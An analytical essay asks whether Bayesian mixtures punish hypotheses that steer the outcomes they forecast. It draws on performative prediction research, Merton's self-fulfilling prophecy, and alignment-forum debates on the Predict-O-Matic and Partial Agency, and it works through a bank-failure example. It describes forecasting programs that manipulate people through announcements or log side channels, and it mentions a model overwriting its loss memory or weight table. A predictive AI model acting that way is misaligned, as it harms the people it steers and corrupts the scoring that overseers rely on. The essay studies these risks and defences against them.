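# Do Bayesian mixtures punish hypotheses that manipulate the data they predict?

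## Mixtures, and forecasts that change what they forecast

A Bayesian mixture forecasts by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses according to their current weights. When the outcome arrives, it moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave that outcome a high probability. The usual theory of such learners treats outcomes as unaffected by the forecast, as rain is. But many forecasts do affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of such forecasts, gives two everyday cases. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts a clear road draws drivers onto it, and the road fills up.

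When forecasts affect the world, a forecaster can build a good record either by forecasting better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to forecast, which they call steering. This raises the question of whether a learner that rewards accuracy also rewards steering. There is an argument that Bayesian mixtures penalize it instead, because the update scores every hypothesis on the same outcome and credits none of them for causing it. Judging that argument requires the update rule and a precise description of how a forecast affects the world.

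### The update, with numbers

Write p_i(y) for the probability that hypothesis i gives to outcome y, and w_i for its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The mixture's forecast is

m(y) = Σ w_i p_i(y)

and once y has happened, each weight changes by Bayes' rule:

w_i ← w_i p_i(y) / m(y)

Suppose two hypotheses about tomorrow's rain each have weight 0.5. Hypothesis A gives rain a probability of 0.9 and hypothesis B gives it 0.3, so the mixture's probability is 0.6. If it rains, A's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and B's falls to 0.25. If it stays dry, A's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125 and B's rises to 0.875. A hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the outcome more probability than the mixture did, regardless of what caused the outcome.

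Over many rounds these factors multiply, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which add. The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats. The highest possible score is zero. On the rainy day A scores −0.105, B scores −1.204 and the mixture scores −0.511. The logarithm of a hypothesis's weight changes by its own score minus the mixture's, which for A is a gain of 0.405. The ratio of A's weight to B's depends only on the difference between their scores, so raising both scores by the same amount does not change the ratio.

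Relative entropy measures how much a wrong forecast costs on average. If the true chances are q and the forecast is p, the expected log score lost by announcing p instead of q is

KL(q||p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 every day, whatever the forecast. Then A loses 0.154 nats a day against a perfect forecaster and B loses 0.339, so A gains on B by about 0.185 nats a day. If it rains on 35 days out of 50, A ends with roughly 10,500 times B's weight. A's forecast is far from 0.7, but the mixture favors A because B's forecast is worse.

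Even a perfect forecaster, who announces 0.7 when the chance of rain is 0.7, loses 0.611 nats a day on average, because the weather is uncertain. If the chance of rain were 0.99, the same forecaster would lose only 0.056. Learning can reduce the relative entropy to zero, but the remaining loss shrinks only if the world becomes more predictable. If a learner rewards any hypothesis for steering the data, the reward comes from reducing this remaining loss.

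### Hypotheses that do things

In textbook probability, a hypothesis is an event, a set of ways the world might be, and events do not act. In a 2020 online discussion of whether Bayesian learners could select for manipulation, a reader objected on these grounds, asking how a static hypothesis could "want" a better score or print a manipulative message.

Those who replied accepted the point for probability theory but rejected it for software. A computer running a mixture has to calculate each p_i, and when the class of hypotheses is rich, each hypothesis may be a program that does more than return a probability. One participant imagined an ensemble of expert models, weighted by past performance, in which every model outputs arbitrary text as well as a probability. "Want" was shorthand for the claim that programs which behave in certain ways tend to gain weight, so that behaviour is more likely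 to be found among the heavily weighted hypotheses. This claim doesn't require any model to have a preference about its own weight.

This seems the right way to settle the question, and it also defines the terms. A hypothesis is a running program, and it steers if running it changes which outcome occurs. But one point from the objection is still useful. The update only reweights programs already in the mixture, so a steering program can come to dominate only if it was there from the start and its forecasts keep beating the others'.

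### How a hypothesis can reach the world

The most obvious way for a hypothesis to influence the data is through the announced forecast, because people hear the mixture's probability and respond to it. Each hypothesis moves that probability only in proportion to its weight. For example, if a hypothesis with weight 0.05 changes its own forecast from 0.5 to 0.9, the announced probability moves by 0.02. The Bayesian update then scores the hypothesis on the same forecast it used to move the announcement.

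A side channel lets a program influence the outcome separately from its prediction. Suppose the system keeps diagnostic logs that each program can write to and engineers read. A program could print stock tips in the log, prompting somebody to act, while stating whatever probability it calculates for the outcome. This influence does not by itself lower the program's log score. It may also be out of proportion to the program's weight, although engineers would presumably look harder at the logs of hypotheses with more weight. One participant in the 2020 discussion dismissed all this as bad implementation. The reply was that few people would give up diagnostic logs to avoid the problem, and that even brains leak signals an electrode can pick up.

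Influence can also extend to later rounds. Today's forecast or log entry may change which questions people ask the system next week. This can happen without a human reader if the system picks its own training examples by how much uncertainty it expects them to remove, because the current state of the hypotheses then helps determine later data. Each update uses only one outcome, but weights carry over, so a program could in principle lose log score in one round and gain back more than it lost in a later one.

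### The response function

The first of these routes, the announced forecast, depends only on the response function φ(m), which is the chance that an event happens once a forecaster has announced probability m for it. If forecasts have no effect, φ is flat. If φ slopes upwards, announcing a higher probability makes the event more likely, and if it slopes downwards, less likely. A forecast m is self-consistent if it is correct after it is announced, that is, if φ(m) = m.

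Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. A closely related term in machine learning is performative stability. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better against the outcomes that this one brought about. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) points out that the two notions coincide whenever the scoring rule is strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, such as the log score, stating the true chances is the only way to get the best expected score.

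One example will serve throughout:

φ(m) = 0.1 + 0.8m

Read it as the chance that a shaky bank fails this month after a trusted forecaster has put the probability of failure at m.

| Announced probability m | Resulting chance φ(m) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

Forecasting a higher probability of failure makes failure more likely, and forecasting a lower one makes it less likely, but forecasts above 0.5 are still too high and those below 0.5 are still too low. Setting m = 0.1 + 0.8m gives 0.2m = 0.1, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

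In this example, the only forecast that is correct once announced is 0.5, which is also the chance at which a yes-or-no event is hardest to predict. Even a perfect forecaster loses 0.693 nats a round there. Announcing certain failure would raise the chance to 0.9, where someone who knew the true chance would lose only 0.325 nats a round on average. Any push towards easier data therefore has to move the announcement away from the correct forecast.

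The curve is a simplification. Its output doesn't depend on how often the forecaster has announced the same number before, and it leaves out log entries, so side channels and effects on later rounds have to be modeled separately.

### From bank runs to an imagined machine

Worries about forecasts that change what they predict are much older than machine learning. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace them to John Venn, who noted in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasting of the economy was impossible, because any economic forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome.

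The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank in 1932 that is solvent and flourishing until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. Merton contrasts this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect its orbit. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at the outset but provokes behaviour that makes it come true. The prophet can then cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, which Merton calls a "reign of error". He also mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which defeats itself, but does not pursue it.

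The prophet's false proof matters for mixtures because they shift weight between hypotheses according to the evidence. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calculates how much a forecast can distort that evidence. In his example, three voters choose between candidates X and Y by tossing fair coins, and an analyst holds the hypothesis that the first voter will choose X. Without an announcement, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1. If the analyst announces that X will win and the second voter responds by voting for X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win favours the hypothesis by only 2 to 1. With other reactions to the announcement, Kopec gets a ratio of 4, or of 3/4, which makes X's win evidence against the hypothesis that led the analyst to predict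 it. If the announcement guarantees that X wins, the ratio is 1 and the win gives no evidence about the hypothesis.

In a mixture, these ratios are ratios of p_i(y). Kopec's probabilities take the announcement into account, but a program's may not. Programs that ignore it will still assign probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the update will treat X's win as stronger evidence than it was, because Bayes' rule does not correct the probabilities that programs supply.

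Economists had meanwhile found an answer to Morgenstern. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, they all found that a correct public prediction exists whenever the response to the prediction is continuous and the outcome is bounded.

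A proof that a valid public forecast exists does not show that a forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since proved that a learner can find valid public forecasts efficiently from data without knowing the response in advance, though such forecasts can be very poor.

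None of these writers had competing programs in mind. That setting came up in 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, where Abram Demski published a parable about the Predict-O-Matic, an imagined universal prediction machine built only to be accurate. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not, by default, begin to issue self-fulfilling prophecies, because a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. A stock analyst who notices that publishing a column will move the share price can look for a column that stays true after publication, but that search is an extra step that plain prediction does not include.

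Demski replied that nobody has to search. In Demski's example, a person often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then tends to do it. The person's behaviour grows more regular, the machine comes to favour the predictions that work best as suggestions, and together they gradually arrive at a self-consistent forecast. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a proof that a Bayesian predictor can settle on a self-fulfilling answer even if all its hypotheses assume that predictions have no effect. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, conceded that a machine that comes to believe in superpredictors might also make such prophecies, with no special awareness of itself.

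The sharpest disagreement, between Lukas Finnveden and John_Maxwell, was about training. Both agreed that when a model is trained on a fixed set of past cases, its predictions cannot affect the data used to score them. But Finnveden argued that if a machine makes live predictions and learns from what happens next, training would favour models that find self-consistent forecasts, because their predictions come true. John_Maxwell answered that this was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, and was not the design under discussion.

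A mixture that updates on live outcomes falls under the case Finnveden considers, because its forecasts affect its data. But Finnveden's argument compares models as if each one's predictions were issued separately and had their own effects. A mixture issues a single forecast, which affects the outcome, and every hypothesis is scored on that same outcome, whether or not it helped cause it.

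## The argument that a mixture punishes steering

A learner trained for accuracy changes its beliefs to fit the world. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, asked why it does not also change the world to fit its beliefs, since either change would improve its score. Demski answers that when the world becomes easier to predict, every part of the learner that predicts well shares the gain, while the disadvantage of making it easier falls only on the part that did so.

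The essay makes this argument about neural networks. Suppose a network's answer to one training item can alter a later item, and a slightly worse answer now would make the later one much easier. Some pattern inside the network produces the worse answer. Training adjusts each pattern by its effect on the current item, so it weakens this pattern on the first item. On the later item, training strengthens whatever pattern exploits the easy question, which may be a different one that was not weakened earlier. Demski calls such patterns parasites. A single pattern could both produce the worse answer and exploit the easy question, but Demski considers this fragile, because training also rewards any other pattern that can give the easy answer. Training also keeps strengthening the patterns that answer the first item well.

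Demski called all this "very rough intuitions" and asked whether anyone could formalize it. That is hard for a neural network because the competing patterns have no clear boundaries, but a mixture has a definite list of competing hypotheses and an exact rule for moving weight between them.

Demski extended the argument to mixtures in the comments on the essay. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the effect came from treating data points as independent draws, since such a learner cannot represent one answer affecting the next question. Demski agreed at first, but then decided that independence didn't matter, because the same argument works for Solomonoff induction. This is an idealized mixture of all programs that make predictions, with more starting weight on shorter ones, and its hypotheses can describe any dependence between one item and the next. Its update still ignores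 how much influence a hypothesis had over the forecast. If the leading hypothesis sacrifices accuracy to make the data easy to predict, and a minor one predicts that data equally well without the sacrifice, the minor one gains weight until the leader has too little left to move the forecast as far as its strategy requires.

### What the weights respond to

Take any two hypotheses, i and j. Only the difference between their log scores affects the ratio of their weights, as in the rain example:

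new ln(w_i / w_j) = old ln(w_i / w_j) + ln p_i(y) − ln p_j(y)

Let q be the true chances of the outcome once every announcement, log entry and human reaction has had its effect. The expected log score of hypothesis i is then

Σ q(y) ln p_i(y) = −H(q) − KL(q||p_i)

where H(q) = −Σ q(y) ln q(y) is the entropy of q, the loss that even a perfect forecaster suffers. The same formula holds for j, with the same H(q). Subtracting one from the other gives

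expected change in ln(w_i / w_j) = KL(q||p_j) − KL(q||p_i)

Making the world more predictable lowers H(q), the loss that no hypothesis can avoid, but H(q) no longer appears in the equation. A hypothesis that halves this loss gains no advantage, because the other hypotheses' scores rise by the same amount.

Steering can still shift weight through the two remaining terms, since moving q changes its distance from each forecast. To gain on a rival in expectation, a hypothesis has to bring q closer, in relative entropy, to its own forecast than to the rival's. It can't do this against a rival that forecasts q exactly, because KL(q||p_j) is then zero and the expected change is −KL(q||p_i), which is never positive. Such a rival is a free rider if another hypothesis's steering produced the chances it forecasts.

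Economists arrived at the same calculation while studying people who learn from the results of their own decisions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) considers someone who chooses an action based on current beliefs, sees an outcome whose probability depends on that action, and updates by Bayes' rule. With two candidate models, the log odds after t periods are roughly the starting log odds plus t times the difference between the models' relative entropies, averaged over the actions taken so far. This approximation holds even if behavior never settles down. A mixture fits this description if its announced probability counts as the action. However, the theorem requires a finite set of actions, so the forecaster would have to round its probabilities, for example to whole percentages. The theorem also assumes that the outcome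 probabilities depend only on the current action, which excludes steering that affects later rounds.

The identity shows which way weight moves for a given q. But q depends on the announcement, which depends on the weights, so the favored hypothesis can change as the weights do. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a monopolist who sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units on average at a price of 10. The monopolist can charge only these two prices and considers only straight-line demand curves within a certain range, which excludes the line that fits both prices. Data from the low price favor lines that recommend the high price, and data from the high price favor lines that recommend the low one. In the only steady state, the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36, so the price never settles. A free rider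 whose forecast is correct after every announcement prevents this kind of cycling, because no change in the weights can make the data favor another hypothesis over it.

### A manipulator and a free rider

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a model in which announcing a forecast m moves the chance of the event from p toward m, making it αm + (1 − α)p. With α = 0.8 and p = 0.5, this is the shaky bank's response function, φ(m) = 0.1 + 0.8m.

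Suppose a new bank of this kind comes up every month, and the mixture contains two hypotheses. The manipulator has weight 0.2 and always gives failure a probability of 0.9. The free rider has weight 0.8 and forecasts whatever chance results. Its own forecast is part of the announcement, so two equations have to hold together:

m = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8q

q = 0.1 + 0.8m

The solution is q ≈ 0.678 and m ≈ 0.722. Steering has worked, since failure is more likely than the 0.5 of the self-consistent forecast and the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.629 nats. The free rider gets the whole benefit and loses 0.629 nats a round on average. The manipulator loses a further KL(0.678||0.9) ≈ 0.185 nats because its forecast is too high. Its total loss is 0.813 nats, which is worse than the 0.693 it would have had if every hypothesis, including itself, had forecast 0.5.

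The free rider also amplifies the steering. If it had kept its forecast at 0.5, with its weight of 0.8, the announcement would have been 0.58 and the chance of failure 0.564. Because it forecasts accurately, it follows the manipulator upwards, which raises the announcement further. Accuracy gains weight in this example, but it also increases the manipulator's effect on the announcement while the manipulator still has some influence.

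How much the manipulator loses depends on its weight:

| Manipulator's weight | Chance of failure q | Free rider's average loss | Manipulator's extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.05 | 0.567 | 0.684 | 0.373 |
| 0.2 | 0.678 | 0.629 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.767 | 0.543 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.805 | 0.494 | 0.041 |
| near 1 | 0.820 | 0.471 | 0.029 |

A manipulator with almost no weight loses badly because it forecasts 0.9 while the event's probability stays at 0.5. With nearly all the weight, it pulls that probability most of the way to its forecast, so it is hardly wrong. Punishment is therefore weakest when the manipulator dominates, which is also when it steers most. Steering then improves the manipulator's record: it loses about 0.50 nats a round, where an honest forecast of 0.5 would lose 0.69. The free rider's record improves more, so the manipulator still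 trails it.

If every round moved the log odds by exactly the expected amount, a manipulator starting at weight 0.99 would take about 125 rounds to fall to 0.5. It would then take just over 20 more rounds to fall to 0.01.

Actual rounds are much noisier. At weight 0.2, the bank fails about two times in three. Each failure multiplies the manipulator's odds against the free rider by 1.33, and each survival multiplies them by 0.31. The odds rise in most rounds but tend to fall over many, so the manipulator can easily look better than it is over a short record. The two multipliers, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 1, as in a fair bet. A standard inequality for fair bets then implies that the probability of the manipulator's odds ever rising tenfold is at most one in ten. The odds grow and shrink like the capital of a gambler betting against correct forecasts. *Prequential probability*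 (2009) tests forecasters by letting a gambler bet against their forecasts, and treats unlimited winnings as evidence that the forecasts disagree with reality.

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) shows that Bayes' rule has the form of the replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection. A hypothesis corresponds to a type in a population, its weight to the type's share, and the probability it gave to the outcome to the type's fitness. Shalizi calls Bayesian updating an especially simple case because fitness does not depend on how common a type is. With steering, it does, because the manipulator's average fitness rises with its own share. In biology, such dependence can let cheats and cooperators coexist, each doing well when rare. Coexistence here would require the manipulator to gain on the free rider at some weight, but the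 last column of the table shows no weight at which it does. If announcements are rounded so that the theorem of Esponda and colleagues applies, the manipulator's weight goes to zero with probability 1.

### Losing now to gain later

In the bank example the manipulator's loss and the easier data come in the same round. Demski's original case separates them. Let the manipulator lose c nats in one round by giving a worse forecast than its rivals. The forecast changes the next round, and a hypothesis that knows about the change then scores g nats better than one that does not. Compared with an uninformed rival that forecast the first round correctly, the totals are:

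| Hypothesis | First round | Second round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulator | −c | +g | g − c |
| Free rider | 0 | +g | g |
| Uninformed rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, suppose c is still 0.185 and any announcement above 0.7 leads the government to guarantee bank deposits. Next month's question is whether a different shaky bank will survive, which has probability 0.99 with the guarantee. Informed hypotheses forecast 0.99 and the uninformed rival still forecasts 0.5, so g = KL(0.99||0.5) ≈ 0.637. After two rounds, the geometric mean of the manipulator's odds has risen by 57 percent against the uninformed rival and fallen by 17 percent against the free rider.

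The manipulator beats the uninformed rival whenever g exceeds c, but it trails the free rider by c however large g is. So a mixture can select for steering for a while. If most of the weight starts on uninformed hypotheses, the manipulator and the free rider both gain weight at their expense, and an observer could not yet tell that steering was a losing strategy. The contest between the manipulator and the free rider decides the outcome only later. Once the manipulator can no longer push the announcement above 0.7, the guarantees stop, and the free rider will start losing too unless its predictions reflect the change.

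The gain g also depends on what rivals fail to predict, so easy data alone do not make it large. If the uninformed rival had learned from experience that guaranteed banks survive, it would also forecast close to 0.99. The second round would be just as easy to predict, but g would be near zero.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs six premises:

1. Weight moves only with the probability that a hypothesis gave to the outcome.
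2. The update scores all hypotheses on one and the same outcome.
3. Steering requires an inaccurate forecast or has some other cost in log score.
4. The mixture contains a free rider.
5. The free rider's starting weight is not too small, and there are enough rounds for it to catch up.
6. No outer process selects hypotheses or whole mixtures by the results they bring about.

Statisticians have defended something close to premise 1 for reasons unrelated to steering. Philip Dawid's prequential principle holds that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy behind the forecasts. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) cites a version by Dawid and Vladimir Vovk that explicitly excludes the algorithm. Bayes' rule satisfies this principle, so it neither rewards nor penalizes steering as such. The manipulator in the bank example loses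 weight only because 0.9 is the wrong number. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, records which action the system took and credits that action with the rewards that follow.

Premise 1 also assumes that programs cannot tamper with the scoring. Wei Dai, commenting on *Partial Agency*, imagined a trained model that becomes capable enough to overwrite the memory location holding its loss, or the recorded answer. Another commenter thought this unlikely because training tends to produce simpler goals than one defined by the contents of a memory cell. Demski took the possibility seriously and limited the argument to cases where "the rules of the game remain intact". A program in a mixture could similarly overwrite the table of weights. Engineers would have to prevent this, and the identity does not help them do so.

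An error in the same discussion shows why premise 2 matters. A commenter argued that evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best performers from a population of models, would favor a model whose present behavior makes its future tests easier. The commenter later withdrew the argument. In this setup, the whole population faces the same easier tests, so models that did nothing to make them easier benefit just as much. The original argument would have been right if each model had faced tests shaped only by its own behavior, because no other model would have shared the benefit.

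Premise 3 holds in the bank example because only a forecast of 0.5 is correct once announced, so any push away from it is a mistake. The premise fails when a program can steer through a log entry while forecasting accurately, or when several forecasts would each come true once announced. In either case, the identity gives an expected change of zero against a free rider, so the mixture does not punish the steering.

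Without premise 4, the manipulator can gain weight relative to its rival instead of losing it. This happens if a rival that always forecasts 0.5 replaces the free rider and the manipulator has more than about 0.73 of the weight.

Premise 6 concerns selection outside the update. Engineers might run a hundred mixtures and keep the ones with the best records, which would favor mixtures dominated by manipulative hypotheses, since every hypothesis in them scores well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out such selection with a design requirement that the results of deploying a predictor never influence which predictor comes next.

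### How long a head start lasts

Demski's claim is about the long run, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked what happens before then. Hubinger suggested that a learner that prefers simplicity may start out favoring models that pursue their goals by every available route, because they may be simpler than models that avoid some routes. Demski granted that manipulators could appear in practice for this reason and proposed treating their starting weight as a separate question from whether they eventually lose.

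In a mixture that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, a free rider 20 bits longer than the manipulator starts with about a millionth of its weight, a gap of 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats. The free rider gains 0.185 nats a round, so it catches up after about 75 rounds.

The estimate of 75 rounds is too optimistic for the bank example. The rate of 0.185 applies when the manipulator has a weight of 0.2, but a manipulator that starts with a million times the free rider's weight has nearly all the weight. The rate is then 0.029, and it rises only as the free rider gains weight. Adding up the expected change round by round gives about 440 rounds before the two have equal weight. With one bank a month, that is nearly 37 years rather than a little over six. In that time, about 140 more banks fail than if the announcement had been 0.5 throughout.

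Meanwhile, a guarantee protects the mixture's accuracy but not the banks. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the dominance property of a Bayesian mixture: the probability it gives to any sequence of observations is at least a hypothesis's prior weight times the probability that hypothesis gave. In log scores, the mixture can therefore never fall more than 13.9 nats behind this free rider in total, however many rounds pass. A mixture that gives the manipulator most of its weight stays within that limit for hundreds of rounds because the steering makes its forecasts nearly correct.

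Twenty bits may also be too large a handicap. A free rider does not need to model why banks fail or what the manipulator is doing. While the manipulator dominates, the chance of failure stays close to 0.82, and a program that forecasts the frequency of past failures will soon come close to that figure. Such a program could be very short. It would lose about 2 nats over the first 100 rounds while learning a fixed chance, and the manipulator would lose about 3 through its constant error. The program does less well later, because the chance drifts down as the manipulator loses weight, and the past frequency lags behind. It would also fail if the manipulator steered differently in each case, towards outcomes with no stable frequency. A free rider would then have to reproduce much of the manipulator's calculation, and its extra length and the resulting delay would depend on how much of that calculation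 it could copy.

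## One forecaster rewarded for accuracy, and several in competition

The manipulator in the bank example loses weight because a free rider gets the same easy data without giving up any accuracy. A lone forecaster has no such rival, so if it seeks the highest expected score, every nat it saves by making the outcome more predictable improves its score, and it will give up some accuracy for that gain. Most research on forecasts that change their outcomes is about this kind of forecaster, and much of it looks for a way to remove the incentive to steer the outcome. Two of the remedies work by removing H(q), the term that already cancels between hypotheses in a mixture.

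### What a proper scoring rule promises

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a forecaster who announces p when the true chances are q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if announcing anything other than q always lowers the expected score. The log score is strictly proper because announcing p instead of q lowers the expected score by KL(q||p). The quadratic score, or Brier score, is also strictly proper. It is minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Announcing p instead of q lowers the expected quadratic score by (p − q)².

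In the definition, q stays fixed while p varies. A proper rule therefore guarantees that an honest forecast gets the best expected score for given chances, but that score is not the same for all chances. As the rain example showed, the log score gives a perfect forecaster a higher expected score when the outcome is more predictable. Under any strictly proper rule, S(q, q) is a strictly convex function of q, so it cannot be the same for every q. This doesn't matter if the forecaster cannot affect q. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy explicitly assumed as early as 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

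Without that assumption, the expected score of announcing m is S(m, φ(m)), in which m appears twice. The performatively optimal forecast is the m that maximizes this score.

### The best announcement about a shaky bank

For φ(m) = 0.1 + 0.8m and the log score, the forecaster maximizes

φ(m) ln m + (1 − φ(m)) ln(1 − m)

which equals −H(φ(m)) − KL(φ(m)||m).

| Announced m | Resulting chance | Unavoidable loss H | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected log score |
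| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.660 | 0.641 | 0.004 | −0.645 |
| 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.471 | 0.029 | −0.501 |
| 0.963 | 0.871 | 0.385 | 0.075 | −0.460 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.342 | 0.164 | −0.506 |

The best announcement is about 0.96, after which the bank fails with a chance of about 0.87. Inaccuracy adds 0.075 nats to the forecaster's expected loss, but making the outcome more predictable removes 0.308. The forecaster stops short of announcing certain failure because the bank still survives at least one time in ten, and the log score's penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. By symmetry, announcing 0.04 earns the same expected score and leaves the bank with a chance of failure of about 0.13.

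The slope of the expected score shows where the incentive comes from:

φ′(m) ln(m / (1 − m)) + (φ(m) − m) / (m(1 − m))

Here φ′ is the slope of the response function, 0.8 in this case. The first part is the reward for pushing the outcome further towards the side the forecast already favors. The second pulls the announcement back towards the chance it produces. Both parts are zero at the honest forecast of 0.5, but this is a local minimum of the expected score. Moving the announcement by a small δ in either direction raises the expected score by about 1.2δ².

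In a mixture, a hypothesis that held nearly all the weight and forecast 0.963 would get the same score of −0.460. But a free rider forecasting 0.871 would score −0.385 on the same banks, so the hypothesis's log weight would fall by 0.075 nats a round relative to the free rider's.

### Where retraining leads

Engineers rarely compute a performatively optimal forecast. When the data change, they usually retrain the model on recent outcomes, deploy it, collect the outcomes that follow and retrain it again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term "performative prediction", studied where this process ends. They describe the world as a function that takes the deployed model and returns a distribution of data. Retraining can settle only on a performatively stable model, which is one that best fits the data it produces.

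One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, announcing 0.5 + θ makes the chance of heads 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable announcement is 0.75, which matches the resulting chance of heads. Under the quadratic score, the optimal announcement is 0.833, although the chance of heads is then only 0.767, because it lowers the expected squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss meets two conditions and the data do not react too strongly to the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere (strong convexity), and its gradient must change no faster than a rate β as the model or the data change. A change of one unit in the model may move the distribution of data by at most ε, where ε < γ/β. Under these conditions there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

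The bank example satisfies all three conditions under the quadratic score, where γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.8. Each retraining replaces the announcement m with φ(m), which is a fifth closer to 0.5. Starting at 0.9, the announcements fall to 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and reach 0.543 after ten rounds.

Each condition is necessary. If every forecast of at least 0.5 prevents the event and every lower forecast causes it, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because no forecast is stable. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a loss with no curvature for which retraining alternates between two extremes, however weakly the data respond to the forecasts.

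Even when retraining converges, the resulting forecast can be poor by the standard of performative optimality. The paper bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when ε is small. In the bank example the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because forecasts only range from 0 to 1. The expected squared error of announcing m about the bank is 0.1 + 0.6m − 0.6m². Retraining converges to m = 0.5, where this error reaches its maximum of 0.25. The best announcements are 0 and 1, which each have an expected error of 0.10.

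That is hardly an objection to retraining if the client wants a forecast that can be taken at face value, but it shows that accuracy after the fact and a low loss are different goals once forecasts have effects. Retraining reaches the accurate forecast because each step takes the latest data as given and picks the forecast that would have fitted them best. Bayes' rule also takes outcomes as given, so a mixture belongs with retraining in this respect.

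In the 2020 paper, the data depend on a model's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead assumes that they depend on the model's predictions. φ rests on the same assumption, since the depositors respond to a prediction of 0.9 in the same way however the program arrived at it.

### Searching for a better scoring rule

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson, shows that replacing the log or quadratic score with another proper scoring rule almost never makes honesty optimal. Write G(q) for S(q, q), the expected score of an honest forecaster. At a self-consistent forecast m, the part of the slope that pulls the announcement back towards φ(m) vanishes, leaving φ′(m)G′(m). Honesty can be optimal only if this product is zero, which requires either that the announcement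 has no marginal effect at m (φ′(m) = 0) or that G is flat there (G′(m) = 0). The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this has probability zero when a smooth response function is drawn at random.

The shaky bank is one of these coincidences, because the log score's G is flat at 0.5, but even there the honest forecast is at a minimum of the expected score. Raising the curve slightly, to φ(m) = 0.12 + 0.8m, moves the self-consistent forecast to 0.6. The expected score has a slope of 0.8 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.32 there, so the forecaster gains by overstating the danger.

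A rule can still bring the optimal forecast close to an honest one if there are only two outcomes. The error of an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

m − φ(m) = φ′(m) G′(m) / G″(m)

The ratio G′/G″ compares the forecaster's gain from shifting the chance with its loss from misstating it. An exponential rule with G′(m) = e^(Km) makes this ratio 1/K everywhere. For the shaky bank, the optimal announcement is then 0.5 + 4/K. With K = 40, the optimal announcement is 0.6, and the resulting chance of failure is 0.58.

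The drawback is that the stakes are very uneven. With K = 40, the rule penalizes a small misstatement about 790 times as heavily when the chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert would stand to win or lose millions at one probability and very little at another, and a trained model might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a tight guarantee has this defect. The disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, such a rule still favors some over others.

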